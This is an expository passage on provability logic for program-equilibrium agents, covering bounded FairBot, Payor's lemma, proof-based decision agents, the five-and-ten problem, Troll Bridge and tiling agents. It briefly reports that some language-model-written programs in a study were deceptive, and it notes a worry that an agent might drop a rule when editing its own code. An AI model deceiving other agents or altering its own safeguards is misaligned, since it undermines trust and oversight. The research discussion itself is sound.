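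The program also came before PrudentBot. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, LaVictoire presented an agent called Masquerade, which had most of the properties the group wanted but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. LaVictoire recalled in his announcement of the paper that the group found nothing better until it had the program. Paul Christiano developed PrudentBot near the end of the workshop.

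## Making the proof search finite

The FairBot of the last section may have to search forever, so no computer can carry out its rule. Critch studies a version that stops. FairBot with limit k, written FBₖ, cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA has a proof of at most k characters that X cooperates with FBₖ:

FBₖ(X) ↔ □ₖX(FBₖ).

The program defects if it checks every text of up to k characters without finding such a proof. It always halts, and if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit it.

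### Why the search seems bound to fail

Suppose two copies of FBₖ play each other. To prove that the second copy cooperates, the first has to prove that the second's search succeeds. That search succeeds only if it finds a proof that the first copy cooperates, which depends on the first copy's search, and so on. Each layer seems to add characters to the proof, so it looks as if no proof will fit within the limit and both copies will defect.

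Tracing the computation doesn't help either, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 100ᵏ texts of k characters, and a record of checking them all is far longer than k characters.

Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this game, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report a larger informal trial in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Across several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. About 95% expected the search to find no proof and the program to defect.

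The copies cooperate once k is large enough. A proof that a search succeeds doesn't have to retrace the search, because it only has to show that one short proof exists. Löb's argument provides a proof of cooperation whose length hardly depends on k.

### What each step costs

Löb's theorem relies on the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, so we need to know how many characters each one adds. We can write longer limits in angle brackets, so □⟨k⟩φ means the same as □ₖφ.

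| Condition | With proof lengths |
|---|---|
| D1 | if φ has a proof of a characters, then □⟨a⟩φ has a proof of at most e(a) characters |
| D2 | PA ⊢ □⟨a⟩(φ → ψ) → (□⟨b⟩φ → □⟨a + b + c⟩ψ) |
| D3 | PA ⊢ □⟨a⟩φ → □⟨e(a)⟩□⟨a⟩φ |

The constant c accounts for the extra characters needed to join two proofs together. The proof-expansion function e limits how long it takes to check a proof within PA. Given a proof of length a, PA can write it out as data and verify it in at most e(a) characters. Critch estimates that e(a) is roughly proportional to a.

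Substituting a particular number for k also lengthens the proof. If PA proves φ(k) for all k, we get φ(1000) by writing 1000 in place of k. In binary, this takes about lg k characters for each occurrence, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. So for large k, each particular case has a proof of at most C lg k characters, for some constant C. Raising k from a million to a trillion adds only about 20 characters per occurrence.

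### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be a sentence about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit that grows with k. Suppose that for all k above some k₁, PA proves

□⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k).

Critch's theorem states that if f grows fast enough, there is a number k₂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k₂. "Fast enough" means that f(k) eventually exceeds e(C lg k) for every constant C. If e(a) is proportional to a, then f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of lg k.

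For two copies of FairBot, let p(k) be the statement "FBₖ cooperates with FBₖ" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and FBₖ cooperates, so PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k). Since k eventually exceeds every constant multiple of lg k, the theorem implies that the copies cooperate for all k above k₂.

The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but uses a second, smaller limit g(k). Each line holds for all sufficiently large k, and C is a constant large enough for every line.

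| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L(k) ↔ (□⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → p(k)) | parametric diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → □⟨g(k) + C lg k⟩(□⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → p(k)) | a short proof of line 1 for this k, and D2 |
| 3 | □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → □⟨e(g(k))⟩□⟨g(k)⟩L(k) | D3 |
| 4 | □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → □⟨g(k) + e(g(k)) + C lg k⟩p(k) | lines 2 and 3, D2 |
| 5 | □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → p(k) | line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | L(k) | lines 1 and 5 |
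| 7 | □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) | a short proof of line 6 for this k |
| 8 | p(k) | lines 5 and 7 |

Line 5 requires the limit in line 4 to be at most f(k), which puts an upper bound on g(k). Line 7 requires L(k) to have a proof of at most g(k) characters, so g(k) has to be at least C lg k. For FairBot, with e(a) proportional to a, we can take g(k) = √k, because for large k, √k is larger than any fixed multiple of lg k, and any fixed multiple of √k is smaller than k.

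The theorem would be false without the growth condition. Let p(k) be the false sentence "k ≠ k" and let f(k) be half of lg k, rounded down. The numeral for k alone has more than f(k) characters, so p(k) has no proof within the limit, and PA can verify this. The assumption □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k) then holds because its premise is false, yet PA doesn't prove k ≠ k. The restatement by Critch and colleagues requires only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of lg k, which this example shows is too weak. The slip doesn't affect their results, which use limits such as k and k/2.

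### Opponents with different limits

The two programs don't have to be copies or share a limit. Critch calls an agent Aₖ G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that its opponent cooperates with it. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code and G is a fixed increasing function. The extra G(ℓ) characters are needed because any sentence about an opponent has to identify its code. An opponent with an enormous limit contains the numeral for that limit, so without them an agent with a much smaller limit might be unable to write down even the last line of the proof.

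If A and B are G-fair, and G and the proof system satisfy suitable growth conditions, there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate whenever m and n are greater than r. G-fairness specifies only when an agent must cooperate, so A and B can have different code and follow different rules in other cases.

### How large the limit must be

Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. To calculate it, someone would have to choose a proof system and an encoding, use them to write out the whole argument, and count the characters. There appears to be no published estimate.

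Critch and colleagues list the problem as open. They ask for a bounded provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and for a version of Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program that returns the limit each agent needs. They give figures only for a much easier proof, that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few for that proof, but a billion characters (about 200,000 pages) should be plenty.

For simplicity, Critch and colleagues' programs search for the proof by checking texts in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the proof's length. But Critch's theorem doesn't depend on the order, and if both programs check the right proof first, they cooperate in a fraction of a second. Proof assistants such as HOL and Coq use heuristics to guide their searches. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two bounded FairBots written this way could find the proof on an ordinary computer,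 but they don't report trying it.

### Bounded agents with unexpected outcomes

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", a bounded version of the reversed program from the last section. With large limits, two CUPODs defect against each other, as the unlimited versions do, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC. CUPOD never exploits an opponent, while DUPOC only makes sure that no opponent exploits it.

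They conclude from this that an organisation about to open its procedures to scrutiny should first move from a policy like CUPOD's to one like DUPOC's. Otherwise, greater transparency could let two organisations confirm each other's expectation of defection.

The conjecture is that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. We got this result for the unlimited versions using the numbered worlds. It is harder to prove for the limited versions, because we have to show that one program's search runs out and that the other program can't prove this.

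CIMCIC is a bounded version of the agent from the last section that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other. Adding a fixed number of characters to a proof that both cooperate gives a proof of the implication, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k/2. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other for the same reason.

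DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. The paper shows that it defects against itself and against CUPOD. The paper also gives mutual cooperation as the outcome against CooperateBot and leaves the game against DUPOC open, but the bounded Löb theorem seems to imply that DIMCID defects in both games. An implication with a false premise is true, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by a few characters to prove "if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects", whoever the opponent is. Finding that longer proof makes DIMCID defect. By the theorem, DIMCID therefore defects even against CooperateBot if its limit on proof length is large enough. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it and DIMCID defect against each other.

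The results also cover agents that randomize their actions. A probabilistic DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the limit is large, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.8, that lower bound is 60%, and if their random choices are independent, the probability is 64%.

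Another open problem in the paper is whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. PrudentBot must also show that its opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is FairBot, this requires showing that a search fails, but the bounded Löb theorem only helps show that searches succeed.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's argument goes through the sentence L, which has no obvious connection to what the agents are doing. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presents a lemma by James Payor that doesn't need L:

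If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2 on line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1 on line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof doesn't use the diagonal lemma or D3. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for it, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. These counts don't measure length in characters.

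Payor's lemma doesn't let PA prove anything new. By the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so Payor's assumption is equivalent to Löb's. But its short proof works for any notion of provability or belief that satisfies D1 and D2, even if D3 fails.

Critch uses the lemma for a group. Take three agents, let E be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let □\*φ mean that all three agents' theories prove φ. Each agent follows this rule:

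Cooperate if your own theory proves □\*E → E.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch reads □\*E → E as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if its members can verify that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. If all three theories prove this statement, all three agents cooperate, so □\*(□\*E → E) → E. The box □\* satisfies D1 and D2 because each theory does, so E follows by Payor's Lemma.

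One commenter worried that an agent would also cooperate if it proved that E has no proof, since □\*E → E would then hold trivially. This can't happen if all three agents use PA, because a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable. If PA proves □E → E, then by Löb's theorem it proves E, so an agent that cooperates only under this rule never cooperates alone.

Agents that use different theories lose this protection. Suppose the first agent uses PA+1, the second uses PA, and the third always defects. PA refutes E, so PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of E. PA+1 therefore proves □\*E → E, and the first agent cooperates with a defector.

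For two players, the corresponding rules are A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A). *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) explains why such agents cooperate using possible worlds, as we did with the numbered worlds:

1. Suppose A is false at some world. Then at some lower world v, □A is true and B is false.
2. Since B is false at v, there is a world u below v where □B is true and A is false.
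3. But □A is true at v, so A is true at u, which is a contradiction.

This argument goes only two worlds down, whereas the post's author needed four for the original FairBot. The rules are the same, though, because the solution of p ↔ □C(p) reduces the equation A ↔ □(□A → B) to A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* also makes this observation, and a follow-up post from July 2026 is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

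### Limits and probabilities in Payor's lemma

Under Critch's post, a commenter who appears to be Critch conjectured a version of the lemma with short, medium and long proofs, without working out the lengths. We can get one from the costs above. Suppose that for all large k, PA proves

□⟨b(k)⟩(□⟨a(k)⟩x(k) → x(k)) → x(k).

Line 2 of Payor's proof becomes □⟨a(k)⟩x(k) → □⟨a(k) + C lg k⟩(□⟨a(k)⟩x(k) → x(k)), and line 5 needs only C lg k characters for each k. So the proof works if b(k) exceeds a(k) by more than any fixed multiple of lg k. The condition doesn't include the proof-expansion function because the proof doesn't use D3.

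An agent that uses such a rule can still be unsafe. Suppose A cooperates if it finds a proof of at most b characters that □⟨a⟩A → B, and its opponent is DefectBot. Since B is false, A is looking for a proof that no proof of at most a characters shows that A cooperates. PA can't prove this kind of statement about proofs of every length, but it can prove the version limited to a characters by checking every text up to that length. If b is exponentially larger than a, that proof fits within b characters, and A cooperates with DefectBot.

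Another commenter sketched an agent that avoids this problem. It cooperates if, for some i up to its limit, there is a proof of at most i characters of this sentence:

If there is a proof of at most i + C characters that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates.

Once the agent finds such a proof, proving that it cooperates takes only C more characters. So the sentence's premise is true, and if PA is sound, the opponent cooperates. The commenter claimed that two of these agents cooperate if their limits are large enough, but didn't write out a proof.

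For probabilities, we can read □x as "the agent's credence in x is above some threshold". D2 then fails, because an agent that is 90% sure of x → y and 90% sure of x may be only 80% sure of y. But line 2 of Payor's proof uses only the weaker rule that if x → y is provable, then so is □x → □y. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that this rule and D1 both hold in a logic by Paul Christiano in which sentences can refer to their own probabilities. A group then cooperates if its confidence in everyone's cooperation meets every member's threshold.

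The credences in this logic are uncomputable, so the result doesn't provide a runnable program. The post's author later called its framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of the intuitions. LessWrong's topic page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

### Simulating the opponent and halting at random

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent's program does, avoids the endless regress without any proofs.

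Suppose two of these programs play with ε = 0.1. Each simulated program has a 10% chance of stopping the chain by cooperating. A player therefore runs 0.9/0.1 = 9 simulated programs on average, and the chance that the chain continues past 50 calls is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. However long the chain is, its last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate.

To see whether a player could gain by submitting another program, suppose that this program cooperates with probability c against the ε-grounded FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. With the payoffs from the last section, the new program's expected payoff is

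1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is below one half, this payoff is largest at c = 1, where it equals 2. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.2. Oesterheld uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, which raises the limit on ε to 2/3.

Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program cooperates against DefectBot with probability ε, so it gets 0.9 on average instead of 1.

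Critch (2023) argues in *Acausal normalcy* that writing proofs is much more efficient than simulation because nested arguments don't cause stack overflows. This is plausible if the programs already know which proof to check, but an alphabetical search for a proof takes vastly more computation than running nine simulated programs. Simulation also works on programs that are hard to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about.

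### Mixing proofs and simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot and, after the small change described in the last section, with PrudentBot. Oesterheld shows more generally that any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium if ε is small enough to make cooperation the best response.

CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot are the easiest pair. If CIMCIC cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying CIMCIC. This is the implication CIMCIC has to prove, so this case doesn't need Löb's theorem.

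The proofs in PA also have to account for random choices, so Oesterheld gives each program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. The proofs then only need to distinguish strings that start with 000 from the rest.

His proofs use unlimited searches, and he considers limits on proof length a minor detail except for PrudentBot. If its opponent relies on a proof search, a real ε-grounded FairBot would usually still have to run that whole search itself.

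### Language models that read and write the programs

Recent work replaces the proof search with a language model's reading of the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict and classify such programs, and had the models submit programs in two-player and evolutionary settings. Some of these programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive.

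In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using its score in the game and the results of software tests. The paper reports that this works in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents must gather food together. It describes the model as an "approximate interpreter", the method as a relaxation of formal verification, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's approach as relying mainly on prompting.

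*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* presents FairBot and Löb's theorem as background. Neither its own method nor prompting a model involves a proof search, so Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting programs will cooperate. A bounded FairBot cooperates only after it has checked a proof, whereas a model can misread its opponent's code and cooperate with a program that defects.

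## Agents that choose an action by proving its consequences

FairBot looks for a proof of one fact about its opponent. A more general agent could try to prove what follows from each of its possible actions, and take the action with the best proven result. It wouldn't need a new rule for every game, because it would reason about the game too.

### A world that contains the agent

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent of this kind. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent pick the policy with the best expected result, given that its algorithm follows that policy. In Slepnev's model, a program U computes a payoff and calls the agent's program A along the way. The agent has the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

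A() = a → U() = u.

It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

His example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take the opaque box alone. The predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's own code:

```python
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == "one" else 0
    if A() == "one":
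        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

PA proves from this code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one. If the agent treated the prediction as fixed and varied only the second call to A, taking both boxes would always look $1,000 better.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that in a world U where only the output of the agent A matters, we could avoid proofs about A by replacing it in U with other programs. But the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, without anyone marking the copies in advance.

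The weakness of this design is that "if I do a, the payoff is u" is an ordinary logical implication, so it is true for every u if the agent doesn't do a.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent, the program A, can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world program U returns whatever A returns. In Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), the agent searches for a proof that taking 5 pays x and taking 10 pays y, where x is greater than y and both are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

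We might expect the search to fail. But let S be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □S → A = 5 | the agent's code, since 5 > 0 |
| 2 | A = 5 → U = 5 | the code of U |
| 3 | A = 5 → ¬(A = 10) | A returns only one value |
| 4 | A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0) | line 3, since a false condition implies anything |
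| 5 | A = 5 → S | lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | □S → S | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | S | Löb's theorem |
| 8 | □S | D1 on line 7 |
| 9 | A = 5 | lines 1 and 8 |

So the agent takes 5. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of S a spurious proof. The proof is valid and S is true, but the second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take 10.

Simplifying S makes the result less surprising. In this world, taking 10 never pays 0, so "A = 10 → U = 0" means that the agent doesn't take 10. The first half of S is trivially true, so S is equivalent to A = 5. The other combinations of payoffs that would make the agent take 5 amount to contradictions. If p stands for "the agent takes 5", its rule is therefore p ↔ □p, which is Henkin's equation.

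If the search has a limit, the argument needs Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, and the agent takes 5 when the limit is large enough. With a very small limit it finds no proof and takes 10, so searching longer makes this agent do worse. Uncertainty about the world doesn't necessarily help. If an agent is 95% sure it faces this choice, the same argument can still apply within that 95%.

This result depends heavily on the agent's default. *Embedded Agency* concedes that it "slightly cheated", because nothing else breaks the symmetry between the two actions. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a version of the agent that looks only for S itself, since such an agent doesn't compare payoffs. To show that the problem is more general, we need an agent that treats both actions the same way.

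### What the argument needs from the search

Benson-Tilsen's agent does this. For each action, it tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The argument that it takes 5 goes as follows:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent records 5 for taking 5 | the code of U and the search order |
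| 2 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0) | if A = 5 is provable, so is ¬(A = 10) |
| 3 | □(A = 5) → the agent records 0 for taking 10 | line 2 and the search order |
| 4 | □(A = 5) → A = 5 | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | A = 5 | Löb's theorem |

Lines 1 and 3 require PA to prove which proof the agent will find first, not just that a proof exists. For line 3, the agent must find "taking 10 pays 0" before "taking 10 pays 10", since both are provable if PA proves that the agent takes 5. These steps can't work for every search order, because the same argument with the actions exchanged would then prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

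Looking at short proofs first protects the agent from spurious proofs in the simple world, where the correct payoffs have very short proofs. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains why this isn't reliable in general. Suppose U performs a long computation before paying out the $10. The natural proof that 10 is better has to cover that computation, while the spurious proof can leave it out and stay short. If the long branch actually pays 0, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

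Slepnev's main example separates the agent from its search. A program Q gives the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5", and let Q search for a proof of X and hand over the first one it finds. Action 2 would in fact give the agent 10. If Q finds a proof of X, the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. PA proves this implication, □X → X, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent checks it correctly, takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

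A comment under *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* points out that Q differs from a normal search only in ignoring the natural proofs. So even if a proof searcher returns only valid proofs, its choice among them can determine what the agent does.

### Taking any action the agent proves it won't take

The usual repair adds a step before the agent compares payoffs:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
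2. Otherwise, find a payoff u for each action a such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Benson-Tilsen credits the first step to Vladimir Nesov. It is usually called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The step is another use of diagonalization, because the agent does the opposite of whatever PA proves about it.

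Slepnev's version gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines at once whether PA proves a given sentence. No computer could implement this oracle, but it lets the agent find out that a proof search would fail without running the search forever.

If PA is sound, the first step never applies. If PA proved A ≠ a for some action a, the agent would take such an action, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore can't rule out either action in the five-and-ten problem.

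This rules out the false conditionals. From the code of U, PA proves A = 10 → U = 10. If it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, it would prove A ≠ 10, which we have just excluded. The same argument rules out any other wrong payoff for taking 10, and any wrong payoff for taking 5. The agent therefore finds exactly the two correct conditionals and takes 10.

Slepnev first wrote that the forbidden proof would make the theory inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. PA can verify the run of an ordinary program that halts, but not the answers of an oracle, so it could prove something false about the agent and still be consistent.

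Another reader asked which system shows what the agent does, given that PA can't. We can answer with the numbered worlds. Suppose that in its first step the agent checks 5 before 10:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A ≠ 5) | T | F | F | F |
| □(A ≠ 10) | T | T | F | F |
| Action | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent takes 10 at every world from 1 onward, so PA+1 proves that it takes 10. If it checked 10 first, the proof would need PA+2.

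### What the rule costs

A real program needs search limits. Slepnev calls such a limit a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines its value. According to a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, versions with time limits came first, and the oracle was a way to remove the limits.

To find the limits the rule needs, suppose the agent first looks for proofs of A ≠ a with up to M characters, then for proofs of payoffs with up to N characters. Let t be the length of the shortest proof of the correct payoff for taking 10. Combining that proof with an N-character proof of a false payoff for taking 10 gives a proof of A ≠ 10 with about N + t + c characters, where c is a small constant. The first step finds this proof only if M is at least that large. Since this agent always halts, consistency is now enough for the argument.

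But t depends on the world. If U contains a long computation, t may be large, and the agent can't know how large until it finds the proof. If M is too small, it may not rule out a spurious proof, but a large M makes an exhaustive search take much more computation.

The rule also makes the agent hard for others to predict. A proof that the agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma would immediately give a proof that it doesn't defect, and the rule would then make it defect. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the oracle version cooperates, and FairBot defects against that version. A bounded FairBot whose limit is a little below M likewise defects against the bounded version.

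Benson-Tilsen also worries that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and that it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

### Searching in a known order

Benson-Tilsen asks whether an agent with an oracle could skip the extra step if we chose its search order well. He analyzes worlds where the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove the correct payoff of each action.

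For each action, the agent records either the correct payoff or the first payoff it tests. If it records a wrong payoff, PA must have proved both the wrong conditional and the correct one. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take this action, so PA proves every conditional about it, including the first one tested.

From the correct payoffs and the first payoffs tested, Benson-Tilsen derives a formula for what the agent does. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the $10 bill, it gives these results:

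| First payoff tested for taking 5 | First payoff tested for taking 10 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| any | 5 or 10 | 10 |

The agent goes wrong if the first payoff it tests for taking the 10 is low and the first it tests for taking the 5 is higher. It always does well if it tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result if we know only the actions and the possible payoffs. If the first payoff tested for some action is below the maximum, there is a world where that action is best and the agent never takes it.

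Testing the highest payoff first has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for that action, which would then look as good as any other.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to rewrite such agents as modal formulas. One of its examples asks about each action in turn whether PA proves that it pays 10, and takes the first action for which the answer is yes. Suppose this agent asks about the $5 bill first. "A = 5 → U = 10" just means that the agent doesn't take 5, so it takes 5 exactly when PA proves that it takes 10. Otherwise it asks about the $10 bill, gets a yes, and takes 10. If p now stands for "the agent takes 10", the rule is

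p ↔ ¬□p.

This is the equation for Gödel's sentence, so the agent takes 10 but PA can't prove that it does. The equation for the agent that took 5 was Henkin's, so PA could prove that the agent would make that mistake.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a world where an agent of this improved kind still reasons in a way that many people find wrong. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

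- 0 for not crossing
- 10 for crossing if PA is consistent
- −10 for crossing if PA is inconsistent

We can use a simple agent that crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing pays 10. Let c be "the agent crosses", and let B be the sentence c → U = −10. PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c → □(c → U = 10) | the agent's rule |
| 2 | □(c → U = 10) → □c | D3 and the agent's rule |
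| 3 | □B ∧ □(c → U = 10) → □¬c | U can't be both −10 and 10 |
| 4 | □B ∧ c → □⊥ | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □⊥ ∧ c → U = −10 | the troll's rule |
| 6 | □B → B | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | B | Löb's theorem |

So PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent takes the stream.

Demski's presentation first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A reader objected that the theorem doesn't work under an extra assumption. In general, P → Q doesn't follow from P → (□Q → Q). The order in the table avoids this problem because line 6 is proved without assumptions.

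Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying off the bridge, but not to the choice itself. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on PA's proofs can't establish that. We would expect the agent to be unsure what happens if it crosses, but it is certain that the bridge will blow up. It seems to reason as if its choice could make PA inconsistent.

### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

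One reader defended the agent by arguing that it crosses only if it has proved that crossing is good. That proof would establish PA's consistency, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. The numbered worlds support this argument, since "the agent crosses" is true only at world 0 and is therefore equivalent to □⊥. Anyone who knew the code and saw the agent cross could correctly infer that PA is inconsistent.

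Demski accepted that this reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but compared it to a mistake in chess. Suppose a player sees that giving up the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but then thinks, "Only bad players give up their queen, and a bad player would miss the checkmate, so I shouldn't do it." The move looks bad only because of what making it would suggest about the player. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that the proof-based agent might be closer to a sensible player than to this one, and put more weight on a version with probabilities.

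In that version, the agent crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays off the bridge if it gives not crossing probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing has a payoff of −10. Then crossing has the lower expected payoff, so the agent would cross only if it gave crossing probability 0, and the bridge would blow up. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing has a payoff of −10, so the agent stays off the bridge.

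The agent refuses to cross almost regardless of the sizes of the payoffs, even if the explosion would reduce its utility by only 0.000001 and crossing safely would yield 10. This refusal is much harder to defend, because an agent that can weigh risks should accept this one. Anyone who thinks the reasoning is correct has to explain why the agent should be certain of the explosion instead of only thinking it possible.

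Several replies try to change the agent instead. One reader pointed out that the original proof fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski answered that we could change the troll so that it also punishes crossing by default. The reader's reply would succeed only if there were a way to choose in advance a default that works for every troll.

Another suggestion is that an agent with limited time might never find the argument, and might cross because it is 99% confident that crossing is safe. Demski replied that bounded provers can also use Löb's theorem, though there is no guarantee that a particular search will find the right proof. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) adds that looser logical reasoning can block the proof, but only by luck, so improving the agent's logic would make its decisions worse. A related proposal lets the agent stop thinking when a line of reasoning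 looks harmful. The agent would have to stop before finding a fairly short proof, yet think long enough for its other beliefs to become reasonable, and nobody in the discussion gave a rule for doing both.

Another reply is that observers can accept the conditional "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" as a fact, but the agent should decide by considering only what crossing would cause. This requires a theory of counterfactuals that differs from logical implication and still applies to actions the agent provably won't take. Soares and Fallenstein call such logically impossible counterfactuals "counterpossibles" in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, and discuss one attempt based on graphical models and another based on proof search. One of Demski's readers proposed adding a causal ordering to logic, so that the agent would accept only proofs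 in which its action causes the payoff, but didn't work out how to define the ordering.

Demski later suggested that agents learn counterfactuals from experience. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could expect to cross this one safely, even though it can prove that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up. Demski thinks any solution must allow an agent's expectations to disagree with its proofs in this way, because the Troll Bridge argument applies to any agent whose expectations always follow logical implication. But the agent must first get the experience, and if it crosses at random to find out what happens, a troll that counts random crossing as a dumb reason will blow up the bridge each time.

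## Agents that approve their successors by proof

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build a new machine to carry on its work, should first check that the result will still pursue its goal. If the agent and its successor both act only on proofs, the agent has to establish something in advance about every proof its successor might find.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They looked for agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve building similar agents. They called this tiling, because the same design repeats like the tiles on a floor.

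### From "proved" to "true"

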